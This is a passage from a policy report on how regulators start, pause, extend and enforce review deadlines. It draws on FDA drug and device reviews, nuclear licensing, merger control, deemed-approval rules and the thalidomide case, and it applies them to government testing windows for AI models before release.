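| As a new submission in mid-February, with priority | Mid-October 2026 |
| Filed over protest in mid-February, under the 2023 terms | Mid-December 2026 or later |

The FDA therefore appears to have refused the application on the last permitted day and then restored the original timetable. It did not treat the revised application as new or make Moderna file over protest. The two lost weeks reduced the FDA's own time for the review.

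The full review then dealt with the objection. In June, agency scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data before a meeting of the FDA's outside advisers (Alvarado, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*, 2026). Two days later, the advisers unanimously supported the vaccine (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026).

The FDA approved the vaccine by the goal date, but on different terms for the two age groups. It gave the vaccine traditional approval for people aged 50 to 64, based on the main trial, and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over, which allows sales while the company confirms the benefit. According to Moderna's 5 August announcement (Moderna, 2026), the accelerated approval rested mainly on the smaller trial, which compared immune responses with those produced by a high-dose vaccine. Moderna still has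 to run another trial in the older group.

Prasad's objection was therefore reasonable for older people, and the FDA seems to have taken it into account. But it was not a good reason to refuse the whole application, since the preference for other vaccines did not apply to people under 65. When an application covers several uses, the drug centre's manual lets staff file the complete parts and refuse the others. Treating the two age groups similarly would have suited this case better.

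It is less clear whether Prasad would eventually have approved the vaccine. He left the FDA at the end of April, and the commissioner, Marty Makary, left soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026), a Reuters report, says that both were forced to resign amid controversies that included this application. The approval shows that the evidence could satisfy the FDA's reviewers and advisers, but it came after the leadership had changed.

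Moderna doesn't seem to have lost any review time. Reuters reported that the company missed the contracting cycle for the 2026 flu season, but with a goal date in August it would probably have missed that anyway. A smaller company might have done worse, because it would have had less money to get through a delay and less press attention to help it get the decision reversed.

### How far a completeness check should go

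Officials who want the check to cover the quality of studies can argue that it saves time. Under a purely formal check, a company could submit every required section, with data files that open properly, and base the application on trials that all failed. Reviewers would spend most of a year on it while better applications waited, and the company would learn of the problem months later than it could have. According to the drug centre's manual, an early refusal can lead to approval sooner because the company starts fixing the problems earlier. The four applications that failed after filing over protest fit this argument, but four is a small number, and the agency that had refused them also made the final decision.

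The case for a formal check on refusals to file is that an official who dislikes a product, or has too many reviews to finish, can refuse an application without having to defend a judgement on all the evidence. A filing review lasts 60 days, involves no public meeting of advisers, and usually leaves no public record. The official can also apply a standard that did not exist when the company designed its trial. This matters a lot when a trial takes years and enrols tens of thousands of people, because a company that has followed written advice cannot go back and change its comparison group.

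The drug centre's rule on trial design is a good compromise. Staff may refuse to file an application because of its trial design only if the FDA had already called that design unacceptable. Otherwise they have to leave the question to the full review. This keeps out companies that ignored a clear warning, and it gives officials a reason to put their objections in writing early. Under this rule the FDA should have filed Moderna's application, because in 2024 it had recommended another comparison without ruling out the one Moderna used. The rule works less well when nobody asked the agency in advance, or when new evidence has discredited a design since the agency gave its advice. A few hopeless applications will get through, but that seems acceptable because the FDA can still reject them after the review.

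A reviewer of AI models would have less reason than the FDA to refuse a submission on its merits. A drug company cannot sell its product until the FDA approves it, so a refusal keeps the drug off the market while the company fixes the problem. Under a voluntary scheme such as the June 2026 order, a developer whose submission was refused could release the model anyway, and the government would lose its chance to test it. Besides the short check of access, documents and version, the government should ask a developer that tested an earlier checkpoint for some evidence that the results still hold. If the developer's own tests look weak, the government has reason to spend more of the 30 days on testing.

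## Pausing, extending and restarting the clock

The decision date can still change after an application passes the completeness check, because reviewers find gaps once they read closely and companies send in new results. If the deadline could never move, an agency would have to reject applications that needed only another month's work, so most agencies can pause, extend or restart the clock. These powers can also make a slow review appear to be on time, depending on who may use them and which days the agency counts.

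### Medical devices: stopping the clock

Companies bring most new medical devices to the US market through a 510(k) submission. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

FDA staff have 15 calendar days to check that the submission is complete. If something is missing, they refuse to accept it and list the gaps, and the clock starts only when the company has filled them (FDA guidance, 2022). If nothing is missing, the clock starts from the day the submission arrived, so the check uses up some of the agency's review time. If staff do not finish within 15 days, the submission goes forward anyway.

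Since October 2023 the FDA has required nearly all companies to use eSTAR, an interactive electronic template. It leads the company through each section and displays "eSTAR Complete" once every section is filled in, so the company should discover most omissions before it submits. The FDA does not expect to run the old acceptance check on these submissions. Instead, staff do a technical screening within 15 days and put incomplete submissions on hold until the company sends a full replacement.

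The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) shows that staff turned back 20.5% of the 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2023, the last year before the requirement, and 5.4% in fiscal 2024. The template probably explains much of this fall, though the FDA doesn't give a cause. The rate has since risen to 7.2% in fiscal 2025 and 8.7% in fiscal 2026 as of 30 June 2026.

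The template seems to have saved companies a rejected first attempt without making the review faster. The average number of review rounds hardly changed, going from 1.67 to 1.69, and the FDA took about as long to decide. A complete form can still contain weak evidence, so the template may have let more weak submissions through to the full review, but reviewers would then probably have had to stop the clock more often, which would have added rounds.

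The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 "FDA days", the calendar days on which the agency is reviewing an accepted submission. Reviewers should send the company their main comments by day 60. They can settle small points by email while the clock runs. For anything larger, they send a formal request for additional information, and the clock stops that day.

The company then has up to 180 days to answer. The regulation lets the FDA treat the submission as withdrawn after 30 days, but the agency automatically gives every company the longer period. When a complete answer arrives, the clock resumes from where it stopped. If the answer leaves out even one item, the FDA treats the hold as unbroken since the original request, so a company cannot restart the clock with a token reply. This is harsh on a company that answers on day 170 and overlooks something. It has at most ten days to fix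 the omission, and the days FDA staff spend finding it also count toward the 180.

Suppose reviewers send a request on day 58, the company takes 120 days to answer, and the FDA decides 30 days later. The company has waited 208 days. The FDA has used 88 and met its goal. The averages for real submissions show a smaller gap:

| Fiscal year of submission | FDA days | Company's days | Total days | Decided within 90 FDA days |
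|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 141.5 | 99.3% |
| 2024 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 143.6 | 98.8% |
| 2025 | 75.6 | 65.7 | 141.2 | 97.9% |

The 90-day goal therefore doesn't cover almost half of the average wait. Waits also vary widely. In fiscal 2025, a fifth of decisions came within 60 days and another fifth took 237 days or more. The average total wait for fiscal 2026 is much lower, at 87 days, but only because the FDA has so far decided mainly the quick cases.

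The FDA and the device industry also share a goal for total time, which includes the days on hold. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives an average of 127 days for fiscal 2023, just inside the goal of 128, and 139 days for fiscal 2024, well over the goal of 124. (These averages leave out the fastest and slowest cases and include some that outside reviewers handled, which partly explains why they are lower than those in the table.) The goal for fiscal 2025 is 112 days. According to MedTech Dive (2026), analysts at the investment bank BTIG calculated an average of about 156 days in the first half of 2026, and the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 again starts with a goal of 128 days and lowers it to 112. The return to 128 suggests that the agency and the companies do not expect to reach 112 soon.

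Even the total leaves out the weeks that a refused submission spends on hold, because it starts only when the FDA has an acceptable one. It also leaves out submissions that never received a decision. Of the submissions from fiscal 2025, companies withdrew 229, and the FDA closed another 157 because the company had not answered fully in time.

A reviewer who is running late could ask an unimportant question just to stop the clock. The FDA data cannot show how often this happens, but at least 40% of first substantive responses came between days 57 and 60, when reviewers had used nearly all their time to respond. An innocent explanation is that reviewers from several specialties collect their questions into one letter and finish it when it is due. Companies can also take advantage of the hold by submitting early and running the last tests during the 180 days.

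If a company volunteers a new use or a new technology for its device during the review, it has to make a new submission and pay a new fee. The FDA's reason is that it would essentially have to restart its review, which would also be true if an AI developer swapped in a retrained model. The rule spares reviewers from assessing a product that keeps changing, but it gives the company a reason to hold back an improvement until the device is cleared.

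### New drugs: moving the date

For new drugs, the FDA works to a calendar date, which it can move later in a few circumstances but does not pause when it asks a question. *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, an agreement between the FDA and the industry, sets the dates. For a drug with a new active ingredient, or a new biological product, the agency aims to act within ten months of the end of the 60-day filing period, or six months for a priority application. For other new drug applications, the same periods run from the day the FDA receives the application. The FDA has promised to meet the date in 90% of cases.

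The FDA may add three months to its review if the company submits a "major amendment", such as the report of a new clinical trial or a substantial re-analysis of an old one. It can do this only once in each round of review. Except in rare circumstances, it should do so only if the new material could resolve the application's problems and lead to approval in the current round. The FDA may also add three months if it finds it needs to inspect a factory the company did not list.

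The dates for a standard application for a novel drug could run as follows:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| FDA receives the application | 1 January 2026 |
| Filing period ends and the clock starts | 2 March 2026 |
| Original goal date | 2 January 2027 |
| Goal date after a major amendment | 2 April 2027 |
| FDA rejects the application on the goal date, and the company resubmits three months later | 2 July 2027 |
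| New goal date if the changes are minor | 2 September 2027 |
| New goal date if they are substantial | 2 January 2028 |

If the drug contained no new active ingredient, the original goal date would be 1 November 2026, two months earlier.

Companies often have good reason to want the extension. Without it, the FDA might have to reject the application on 2 January 2027 because it had not finished reading the new trial. The company would then have to resubmit, and a resubmission with substantial new material gets a six-month clock, compared with three months for the extension. But the extension does not depend on when the amendment arrives. If the company sent the trial report in May 2026, the FDA could still add three months, even though it would already have had more than seven months to read it.

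An agency short of time could also gain time by classifying an ordinary answer to one of its questions as a major amendment. The rule that the material must be able to lead to approval limits this, but the FDA decides whether the material could. A company that disagrees is unlikely to challenge the people who are about to judge its drug.

When the FDA extends a review goal, it counts the goal as met if it meets the new date. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* lists Encelto, an eye implant with priority status that the agency approved after 10.5 months. The normal goal for such a product is eight months from receipt, but the FDA records the goal as met, so it must have extended the date.

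When the FDA rejects an application, it ends the round by sending a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The company can then resubmit, which starts a new, shorter clock. A Class 1 resubmission contains only small items, such as revised labelling, safety updates or minor clarifications, and the FDA aims to act on it within two months. A Class 2 resubmission contains anything more, such as material that outside advisers would need to discuss, and the FDA aims to act on it within six months.

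The shorter clocks make sense because reviewers have already read most of the file. But a timely rejection meets the goal just as an approval does, so the on-time rate is a poor measure of when patients get a drug. For applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of the others in the first round, according to preliminary data. The rest needed at least one more round or were never approved.

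The FDA report separates the agency's time from the company's. Iterum Therapeutics took 47 months to win approval for its antibiotic Orlynvah. The FDA used 14 of those months, and the company took the other 33 to resubmit after a rejection. Cipla's application for an HIV combination went through nine rounds in 78 months, and the FDA had it for almost 52 of them. The agency met its goal in every round.

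Cipla's case shows that an agency can report a perfect on-time record for a decision that took six and a half years. The FDA wasn't necessarily at fault, because each rejection may have had good grounds. Anyone judging a review system needs the total time and the number of rounds as well as the share of goals met.

### Reactors: asking questions while the clock runs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff send formal requests for additional information during a review, much as device reviewers do. The agency's rules let them deny the application if the company does not answer within 30 days or another period stated in the request. While they wait, staff can often continue reviewing other parts of a reactor application.

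Without a deadline or a fee cap, the company bears most of the burden of a long exchange, even if a better-prepared reviewer would not have needed to ask. The company therefore has a strong reason to answer well, but the agency has little reason to ask fewer questions.

The 2025 executive order and the new fee caps shift some of this burden to the agency. Only applicant failure can stop the order's 18-month clock, so the clock keeps running while the agency waits for an answer that arrives complete and on time. Three rounds of questions with 30 days for each answer would use up three of the 18 months, unless staff could work on other parts of the application while they waited. A late or incomplete answer can shift the burden back to the company.

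This seems a fairer division, but much then depends on what counts as a complete answer. Staff who have fallen behind would benefit from finding an answer inadequate, and they are also best able to judge it. The managers who must approve such a finding have the same deadline. The device reviewers' rule that one missing item keeps the clock stopped is clearer, but it would be harsh for a reactor, where a single request can cover dozens of technical points.

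It is also much harder in a short review for reviewers to do other work while they wait for answers to their questions. If an AI developer took a week to answer one question during a 30-day period of access, almost a quarter of the period would be gone.

### Mergers: buying time by agreement

In merger control, by contrast, the companies can go ahead if the government does nothing. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before completing it. The wait is 15 days for a cash tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares for cash. The government can still sue to undo a merger after the companies complete it.

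If officials have serious concerns, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the waiting period ends. They do so in only a few of every hundred notified deals. The request extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied or, in a cash tender offer, ten days after the buyer has. Compliance often takes months, because the companies may have to search many employees' files and hand over large numbers of documents.

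Officials and companies each control part of the delay. Officials decide how much to ask for, and a very broad request can hold up a deal for longer than the buyer's financing lasts. The companies decide how fast to answer. If they quickly produce everything and declare that they have complied, officials have 30 days to read it all and decide whether to go to court. To give officials more time, the two sides often sign a timing agreement, in which the companies promise to wait longer before closing, commonly until 60 to 90 days after they comply. Companies accept because officials who feel rushed are more likely to sue.

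The companies can also give officials more time without a second request. The buyer withdraws its notification before the 30 days are up and refiles it, which starts a new 30 days and gives officials about 60 days in all. The buyer can do this once without paying another filing fee, which exceeds $2 million for the largest deals, if it refiles within two business days and the terms have not materially changed.

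Refiling is useful when officials have only one or two questions left and could answer them in a few more weeks. Both sides avoid a second request, which is expensive to answer and slow to read. The companies risk losing a month and receiving a second request anyway. Officials could also exploit refiling by hinting at a second request whenever they are busy, and a buyer would find it hard to tell whether the concern was real.

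A refiled merger notification describes essentially the same deal, so reviewers can spend all 30 extra days on the original question, which almost certainly helps. A major amendment to a drug application extends the review by three months but also gives reviewers more to read. If the amendment adds a new trial, they may be no better off than before.

### The tools compared

The table includes only the routes described above. "New material" means something the applicant adds or changes, not a gap the agency has found.

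| Tool and its effect | Who can use it | Does new material from the applicant trigger it? | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to accept a 510(k): the clock does not start until the gaps are filled | FDA | No | Staff refuse over a trivial gap, and the time already spent disappears from the figures |
| Hold on a 510(k): the clock stops for up to 180 days | FDA | No | Staff ask a minor question when they are running late; the company submits early and finishes its tests during the hold |
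| New 510(k): the review starts again | FDA requires it; the company submits | Yes, if the company volunteers a new use or technology | The company hides an improvement until it has clearance |
| Major amendment to a drug application: three more months, once per round | FDA | Yes | Staff classify an ordinary answer as major; the company holds back a trial report and sends it late to avoid a rejection |
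| Unlisted drug factory: three more months | FDA | No, the company's omission does | Staff use a small omission to gain time on other parts of the review |
| Drug resubmission: a new clock of two or six months | The company, after a rejection | Yes | Staff reject an application to meet the date, then get a new one |
| Finding of applicant failure in a reactor review: the clock may stop and the fee cap may rise | NRC | Sometimes, if the company significantly changes its design; late or incomplete answers can also count | Staff who are behind judge an adequate answer incomplete |
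| Second request in a merger: the wait lasts until 30 days after both companies comply | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | No | Officials ask for far more than they need; the companies declare compliance early and force a quick decision |
| Withdrawing and refiling a merger notification: a fresh 30 days | The buyer | No, and the deal must stay materially the same | Officials hint at a second request to get more time |

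## What happens when the regulator misses its deadline

Agencies sometimes miss their deadlines even when they can pause or extend the clock. Some laws attach no consequence to this, while others let the applicant go ahead as if the agency had approved the application.

### From no consequence to automatic approval

| Consequence | Example | The applicant's position the next day |
|---|---|---|
| None | The FDA misses its goal date for a single drug | Still waiting |
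| A report | The NRC misses an ADVANCE Act deadline and has to explain itself to Congress if the delay reaches 90 days | Still waiting |
| Lost fees | An English council takes more than 26 weeks over a large building project and has to refund the fee | Still waiting, but with the money back |
| A right to sue | A US town takes more than 150 days over a new cell tower | Can ask a court to step in |
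| Waiver | A US state takes more than a year to certify that a dam meets its water standards | No longer needs the state's certificate, but still needs a federal licence |
| Deemed approval | A US town takes more than 60 days over a small change to an existing cell tower | Can start building |

A report or a refund gives the agency a reason to hurry, but it doesn't give the applicant an answer. Taking money away can also lengthen the delay. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a study of drug reviews, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out that cutting a slow agency's budget may deprive it of the resources it needs to speed up. English councils can avoid the refund if the applicant agrees in writing to a later date. Many applicants agree, because a council that has to decide at once may well refuse.

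If an applicant sues over a missed deadline and wins, the court usually orders the agency to decide but leaves the decision itself to the agency. The lawsuit may also take longer than the agency would have taken to decide.

A company that does not need permission, as under the voluntary 30-day AI window, can go ahead when the time runs out, even if no law treats the agency's silence as approval.

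### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

The US drug law of 1938 required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but it did not require the agency's approval. An application took effect 60 days after the company filed it unless the FDA objected. The agency could postpone that date in writing, but only to the 180th day after filing. Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical officer in 1960, recalled that at least one drug had gone on sale simply because the 60th day had passed, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

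In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that Germans could already buy without a prescription. It was only the second application Frances Kelsey had handled. She reviewed it with a chemist and a pharmacologist from other departments, and they found it "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

On 10 November, with the 60 days almost over, Kelsey wrote to the company. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, her letter said that the animal and human studies were incomplete and that the company had not looked at long-term safety. She neither approved nor rejected the drug. The FDA treated an incomplete application as not yet properly filed, so the 60 days started again when the company sent more information.

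An FDA historian told WTOP for *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that the same thing happened several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that Merrell's staff telephoned her repeatedly, complained to her superiors and called her criticisms "slightly libelous".

In November 1960, Kelsey thought the evidence that thalidomide was safe was poor, but she did not know that it caused birth defects. That winter, a report of nerve damage in British patients gave her a more specific worry. Doctors publicly linked the drug to birth defects only in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell withdrew its application in the spring of 1962 (Los Angeles Times, 2015). More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities.

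If Kelsey had let the 60 days run out instead of calling the application incomplete, Merrell could have sold the drug from November 1960. Even the longest postponement the law allowed would have ended in March 1961, eight months before the drug was withdrawn in Germany. The FDA could have refused the application outright, but it would then have had to offer Merrell a hearing and defend its refusal with the evidence it had at the time.

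The rule covered only sales, and Merrell had meanwhile given American doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called trials. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States.

In October 1962, the U.S. Congress changed the rule and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Since then, no company may sell a new drug across state lines unless an approval is in effect (Justia, *2016 US Code*, 2016). Congress gave the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if the FDA takes longer, the drug stays off the market.

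The change did not apply to drugs already on sale. According to the text on GovInfo, an application in effect on the day before the amendments became law counted as approved. The FDA then had to check whether those older drugs worked, and more than 20 years later it had found over 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Undoing an approval therefore took far longer than the 60 days in which a drug could originally go on sale.

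Thalidomide is the strongest case against automatic approval, but one case does not show how often such delays are worthwhile. Kelsey would have held up a good drug for just as long if its application had contained too little evidence, and nobody would have written about the patients who went without it.

### Cell towers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telephone services, sets deadlines called shot clocks for local governments deciding whether a company may put up a cell tower. A 1996 federal law requires towns and counties to act within a reasonable time, which the FCC interpreted in 2009 as 90 days for adding antennas to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. If a town takes longer, the company has 30 days to sue. The court presumes that the delay was unreasonable, but the town can try to justify it. In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the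 FCC's authority to set these deadlines.

Congress went further in 2012 by barring towns from refusing changes to an existing tower that leave its dimensions substantially the same. The FCC then gave towns 60 days to act on such a request, and it treats the request as granted if the town misses that deadline. The company has to notify the town in writing before the grant takes effect, and either side can take a dispute to court.

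Deemed approval is fairly safe here because the town has little to decide beyond whether the change is small enough, and if the town misses something, a court can order the company to take the equipment down.

A town can stop the 60-day clock by finding the application incomplete, but the FCC limits how it can do this. The town has 30 days to send a notice listing the missing documents and the rule that requires each one. The clock resumes when the company answers. The town then has ten days to say that something on the list is still missing, and it cannot add new items.

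Suppose a company applies on 1 June and the town sends a list of missing documents on 25 June, after 24 days. If the company answers on 20 July, the town has 36 days left and must decide by 25 August. If the town instead sends its list on 11 July, the list is too late to stop the clock, and the company can treat the request as granted after 31 July, even if half the documents are missing.

The FCC also uses automatic grants for some of its own decisions. Syfert's *47 C.F.R. § 1.10014* reproduces a rule under which certain international filings may take effect on a fixed date unless the FCC tells the applicant otherwise.

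### Building permits in California

California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 sets a default outcome for missed deadlines at both the completeness check and the decision. After a developer applies to build, the city or other agency has 30 days to say in writing whether the application is complete. If it does not reply, the application counts as complete. If it finds gaps, it has to list them, and each resubmission starts another 30 days. A local agency cannot then ask for anything that was not on its first list. The developer can appeal a finding of incompleteness, and if the agency does not decide the appeal within 60 days, the application also counts as complete.

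An agency therefore cannot hold an application in the completeness check just by ignoring it. But an application that counts as complete may still be missing drawings. The agency then has to decide with what it has, and it may refuse the application.

The deadline for the decision is longer and harder to enforce. It generally runs from the end of the state's separate environmental review, for example 60 days after the agency finds that the project is exempt, or 180 days after it certifies a full environmental report, so an agency that wants more time can take it during that review. If the agency misses the deadline, the project counts as approved only if the public has had the notice that the law requires. The developer can send that notice itself, with a warning that the project will be approved if the agency does not act within 60 days.

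The notice protects neighbours, who may not know that a clock is running and would otherwise lose their chance to object because of an official's delay. Patients got no such notice under the 1938 drug law.

### Share offerings

Companies do not always want automatic approval. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the document a company files before selling shares to the public takes effect after 20 days, and an amendment usually restarts the 20 days. But nearly every company making its first public offering includes a standard paragraph that delays this until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declares the document effective.

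The company has good reasons to give up the automatic date. The SEC's staff may catch errors that investors could later sue over, and the agency can suspend a sale if it finds the document misleading. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, when the SEC had few staff at work, some companies left the paragraph out. Navan, which sells travel software, went public that way in October. The automatic rule was useful when the agency could not act, but companies otherwise preferred to be reviewed.

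### Hoopa Valley and the one-year limit

A company that wants a federal licence for a hydroelectric dam also needs the state to certify that the project will meet the state's water standards. The state can block the licence by refusing. But under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state that does not act within a reasonable period, "which shall not exceed one year", loses this power for that project (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, 2020, in an order on a Californian case). FERC, which licenses the dams, can then proceed without the certificate.

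States often avoided the one-year limit with the company's help. Just before the year ended, the company withdrew and resubmitted its request, and the state counted another year from that date.

PacifiCorp, a power company, applied to FERC in 2004 for a new licence for its dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California, and asked the two states for certificates in 2006. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor, a 2010 agreement required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests every year while the parties worked on a longer-term plan for the river. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and was not part of the agreement, argued that the states had long ago lost their power to refuse the certificates.

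The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in January 2019. In an opinion by Judge Sentelle (2019), the court considered whether states waive their authority by agreeing to count a resubmitted request as new. It held that the resubmissions did not start new periods, so both states had waived their authority (Justia's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019)).

The ruling was easy to apply because PacifiCorp had sent the same request each year. As JD Supra notes, the court did not decide how different a request has to be to count as new. A regulator would face that question if an applicant changed its product during the review.

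FERC then found that several other states had waived their power after asking companies to withdraw and resubmit, though by early 2021 it had also found no waiver in some cases (Troutman Energy Report, 2021). In 2021 and 2022 two other appeals courts overturned some of FERC's findings of waiver because it had too little evidence that the states had agreed to the delay. The D.C. Circuit (2025) described its 2019 ruling as covering agreements made "solely with the intention of delaying certification". It found no waiver in the 2025 case because the utility had resubmitted for its own reasons.

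The result now depends on who wanted the delay and why, which is much harder to establish than whether a year has passed. A state that runs short of time can also avoid the question by refusing the request "without prejudice", as the NRC did with Oklo. The company may wait as long as before, but with a refusal on record.

### Approvals just before the deadline

If missing a deadline hurts a regulator, its officials may decide too quickly to meet it. The best evidence on this concerns the FDA, which since 1992 has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising to decide most applications by a goal date. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law forces the agency to meet that date. But Carpenter and colleagues say that it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid for reviewers.

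The promise coincided with much faster reviews. KFF Health News reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. The fees also paid for more staff, so the deadlines were probably not the only cause.

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter published a study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared new drugs, submitted since 1993, that the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with those it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline group. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that a company stopped selling a form of the drug, such as a particular tablet strength, were 3.3 times as high. All three estimates had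 wide margins of error.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Its own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but too few to be statistically significant (CTV News). Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said it would not approve a drug if it was not ready and could always refuse one. Her deputy, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*).

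Carpenter then admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, which combine warnings and withdrawals:

| Version | Near the deadline | At other times | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | about 5.3 |
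| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | about 3.4 |

The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result a lot, as the correction did.

The 2012 study, by Carpenter and three other colleagues, tested the timing of approvals and the safety of the drugs separately. For timing, they used 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and that chance then fell about twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines, there was no such peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and moved to the tenth month when the deadline changed to 10 months.

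This is convincing evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. The sharp fall afterwards also fits the study's observation that the agency had less reason to hurry a drug that was already late. But part of the fall must come from applications that the FDA rejected on time and companies had not yet resubmitted.

To assess safety, Carpenter and colleagues compared 337 drugs, controlling for the disease each one treated, its priority status, the company's experience and other factors. After a near-deadline approval, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high (roughly 1.2 to 9, based on the standard errors), and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high (roughly 1.5 to 32). Near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. The difference in discontinued forms was significant in the 2008 study but not in this one.

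Near-deadline approval and later safety problems are probably linked, but the cause is less clear. The study counts time from the first submission, so a drug that the FDA first rejected and then approved on the last day of its second review falls in the "other times" group, even though the second review also had a deadline. This may explain why Throckmorton saw far more deadline approvals than Carpenter did. It also means that some of the comparison drugs had an extra round of review, which could have made them safer even if nobody had rushed the near-deadline approvals.

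Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from rushing the end of the review, when staff consult outside advisers and settle the warnings on the label. A 2003 survey by government inspectors found that FDA staff worried about this too. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs, but the evidence that this was true of near-deadline drugs in particular was weaker.

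Officials might still hurry if formal deadlines were abolished. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, even though no rule requires it. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious harm. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before the final go-ahead.

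In the FDA studies, the agency could still reject a drug at the deadline, or miss the deadline without the drug being approved automatically. Nobody has comparable figures for a modern drug regulator that must meet its deadline to prevent automatic approval. If the risk of losing fees was enough to move approvals into the last two months before the deadline, the risk of an unexamined drug going on sale should cause an even stronger rush, though it might lead to more refusals as well as more approvals.

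### When a wrong approval cannot be undone

Supporters of deemed approval can argue that delay does permanent harm too, since some patients die while waiting for an effective drug. A deadline that officials can miss without consequence may not prevent these deaths. An agency can still refuse under deemed approval, but it must do so, and give a reason, before the deadline.

The main objection to automatic approval is that it lets through the applications the agency has examined least. An agency is most likely to run out of time when it is understaffed or the product is unfamiliar, and both make a mistake more likely. A company could also submit many applications at once and hope that some reach the deadline unread. And an automatic approval has no conditions, such as a warning on the label, because nobody has written any.

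How much a missed deadline matters depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do. Suppose reviewers reach the deadline and need three more months, and there is a 2% chance that the product is dangerous. If they wait, there is a 98% chance that they delay a good product for nothing. If the extra review would certainly catch the danger, waiting is worth it when a wrong approval would do more than 147 times as much harm as delaying a good product by one month (0.98 × 3 ÷ 0.02). If the review would catch the danger only half the time, the threshold doubles to 294.

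A small change to a cell tower would rarely meet either threshold, while a sedative that thousands of pregnant women take could easily meet both. Publishing an AI model's weights might also meet both, since the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, but nobody has a good estimate of the probability or the harm in this case.

The calculation assumes the agency's speed is fixed, but supporters of deemed approval expect the threat of automatic approval to make the agency faster. That is plausible if the agency is slow out of habit, but much less so if it lacks staff, because it will then look for a way to stop the clock instead.

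When a missed deadline could mean automatic approval, the agency's easiest way to prevent it is usually to find the application incomplete. A refusal requires evidence against the product and may lead to a hearing or a lawsuit, while a finding of incompleteness requires only a list of gaps. The agency can also still approve the product later. The company will try to show that it had sent everything by a certain date, because if it is right, it may already have its approval. Both sides then argue over what the file contained instead of whether the product is safe.

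The FCC and California limit this tactic by making the agency list at the start everything that is missing. This works for towers and buildings, because a town can know in advance which documents it needs. It would have worked badly for thalidomide, because Kelsey did not ask about nerve damage in patients or effects on unborn children in her letter of November 1960. She had no particular reason to yet, and she raised both questions in 1961. If the FCC's rule had bound her to her first list, Merrell could have answered the original points and sold the drug that year.

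For products like these, it is better to treat the regulator's silence as a refusal that the applicant can challenge. US law does this for people who claim compensation from a federal agency for an injury. If the agency has not decided within six months, the claimant can treat the claim as denied and go to court. A drug company or an AI developer with the same right could get a judge to examine a long delay, and the product would stay off the market in the meantime. The court would probably be slow and know less about the product than the agency, so this would help a company with a well-documented complaint more than one that needed an answer soon.

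## Where the clock starts in today's reviews of AI models

No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires AI developers to wait for government approval before releasing a model. Most current arrangements only set out what developers should disclose and by when. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is the only one that sets a period for officials to examine the model itself.

### How each arrangement counts time

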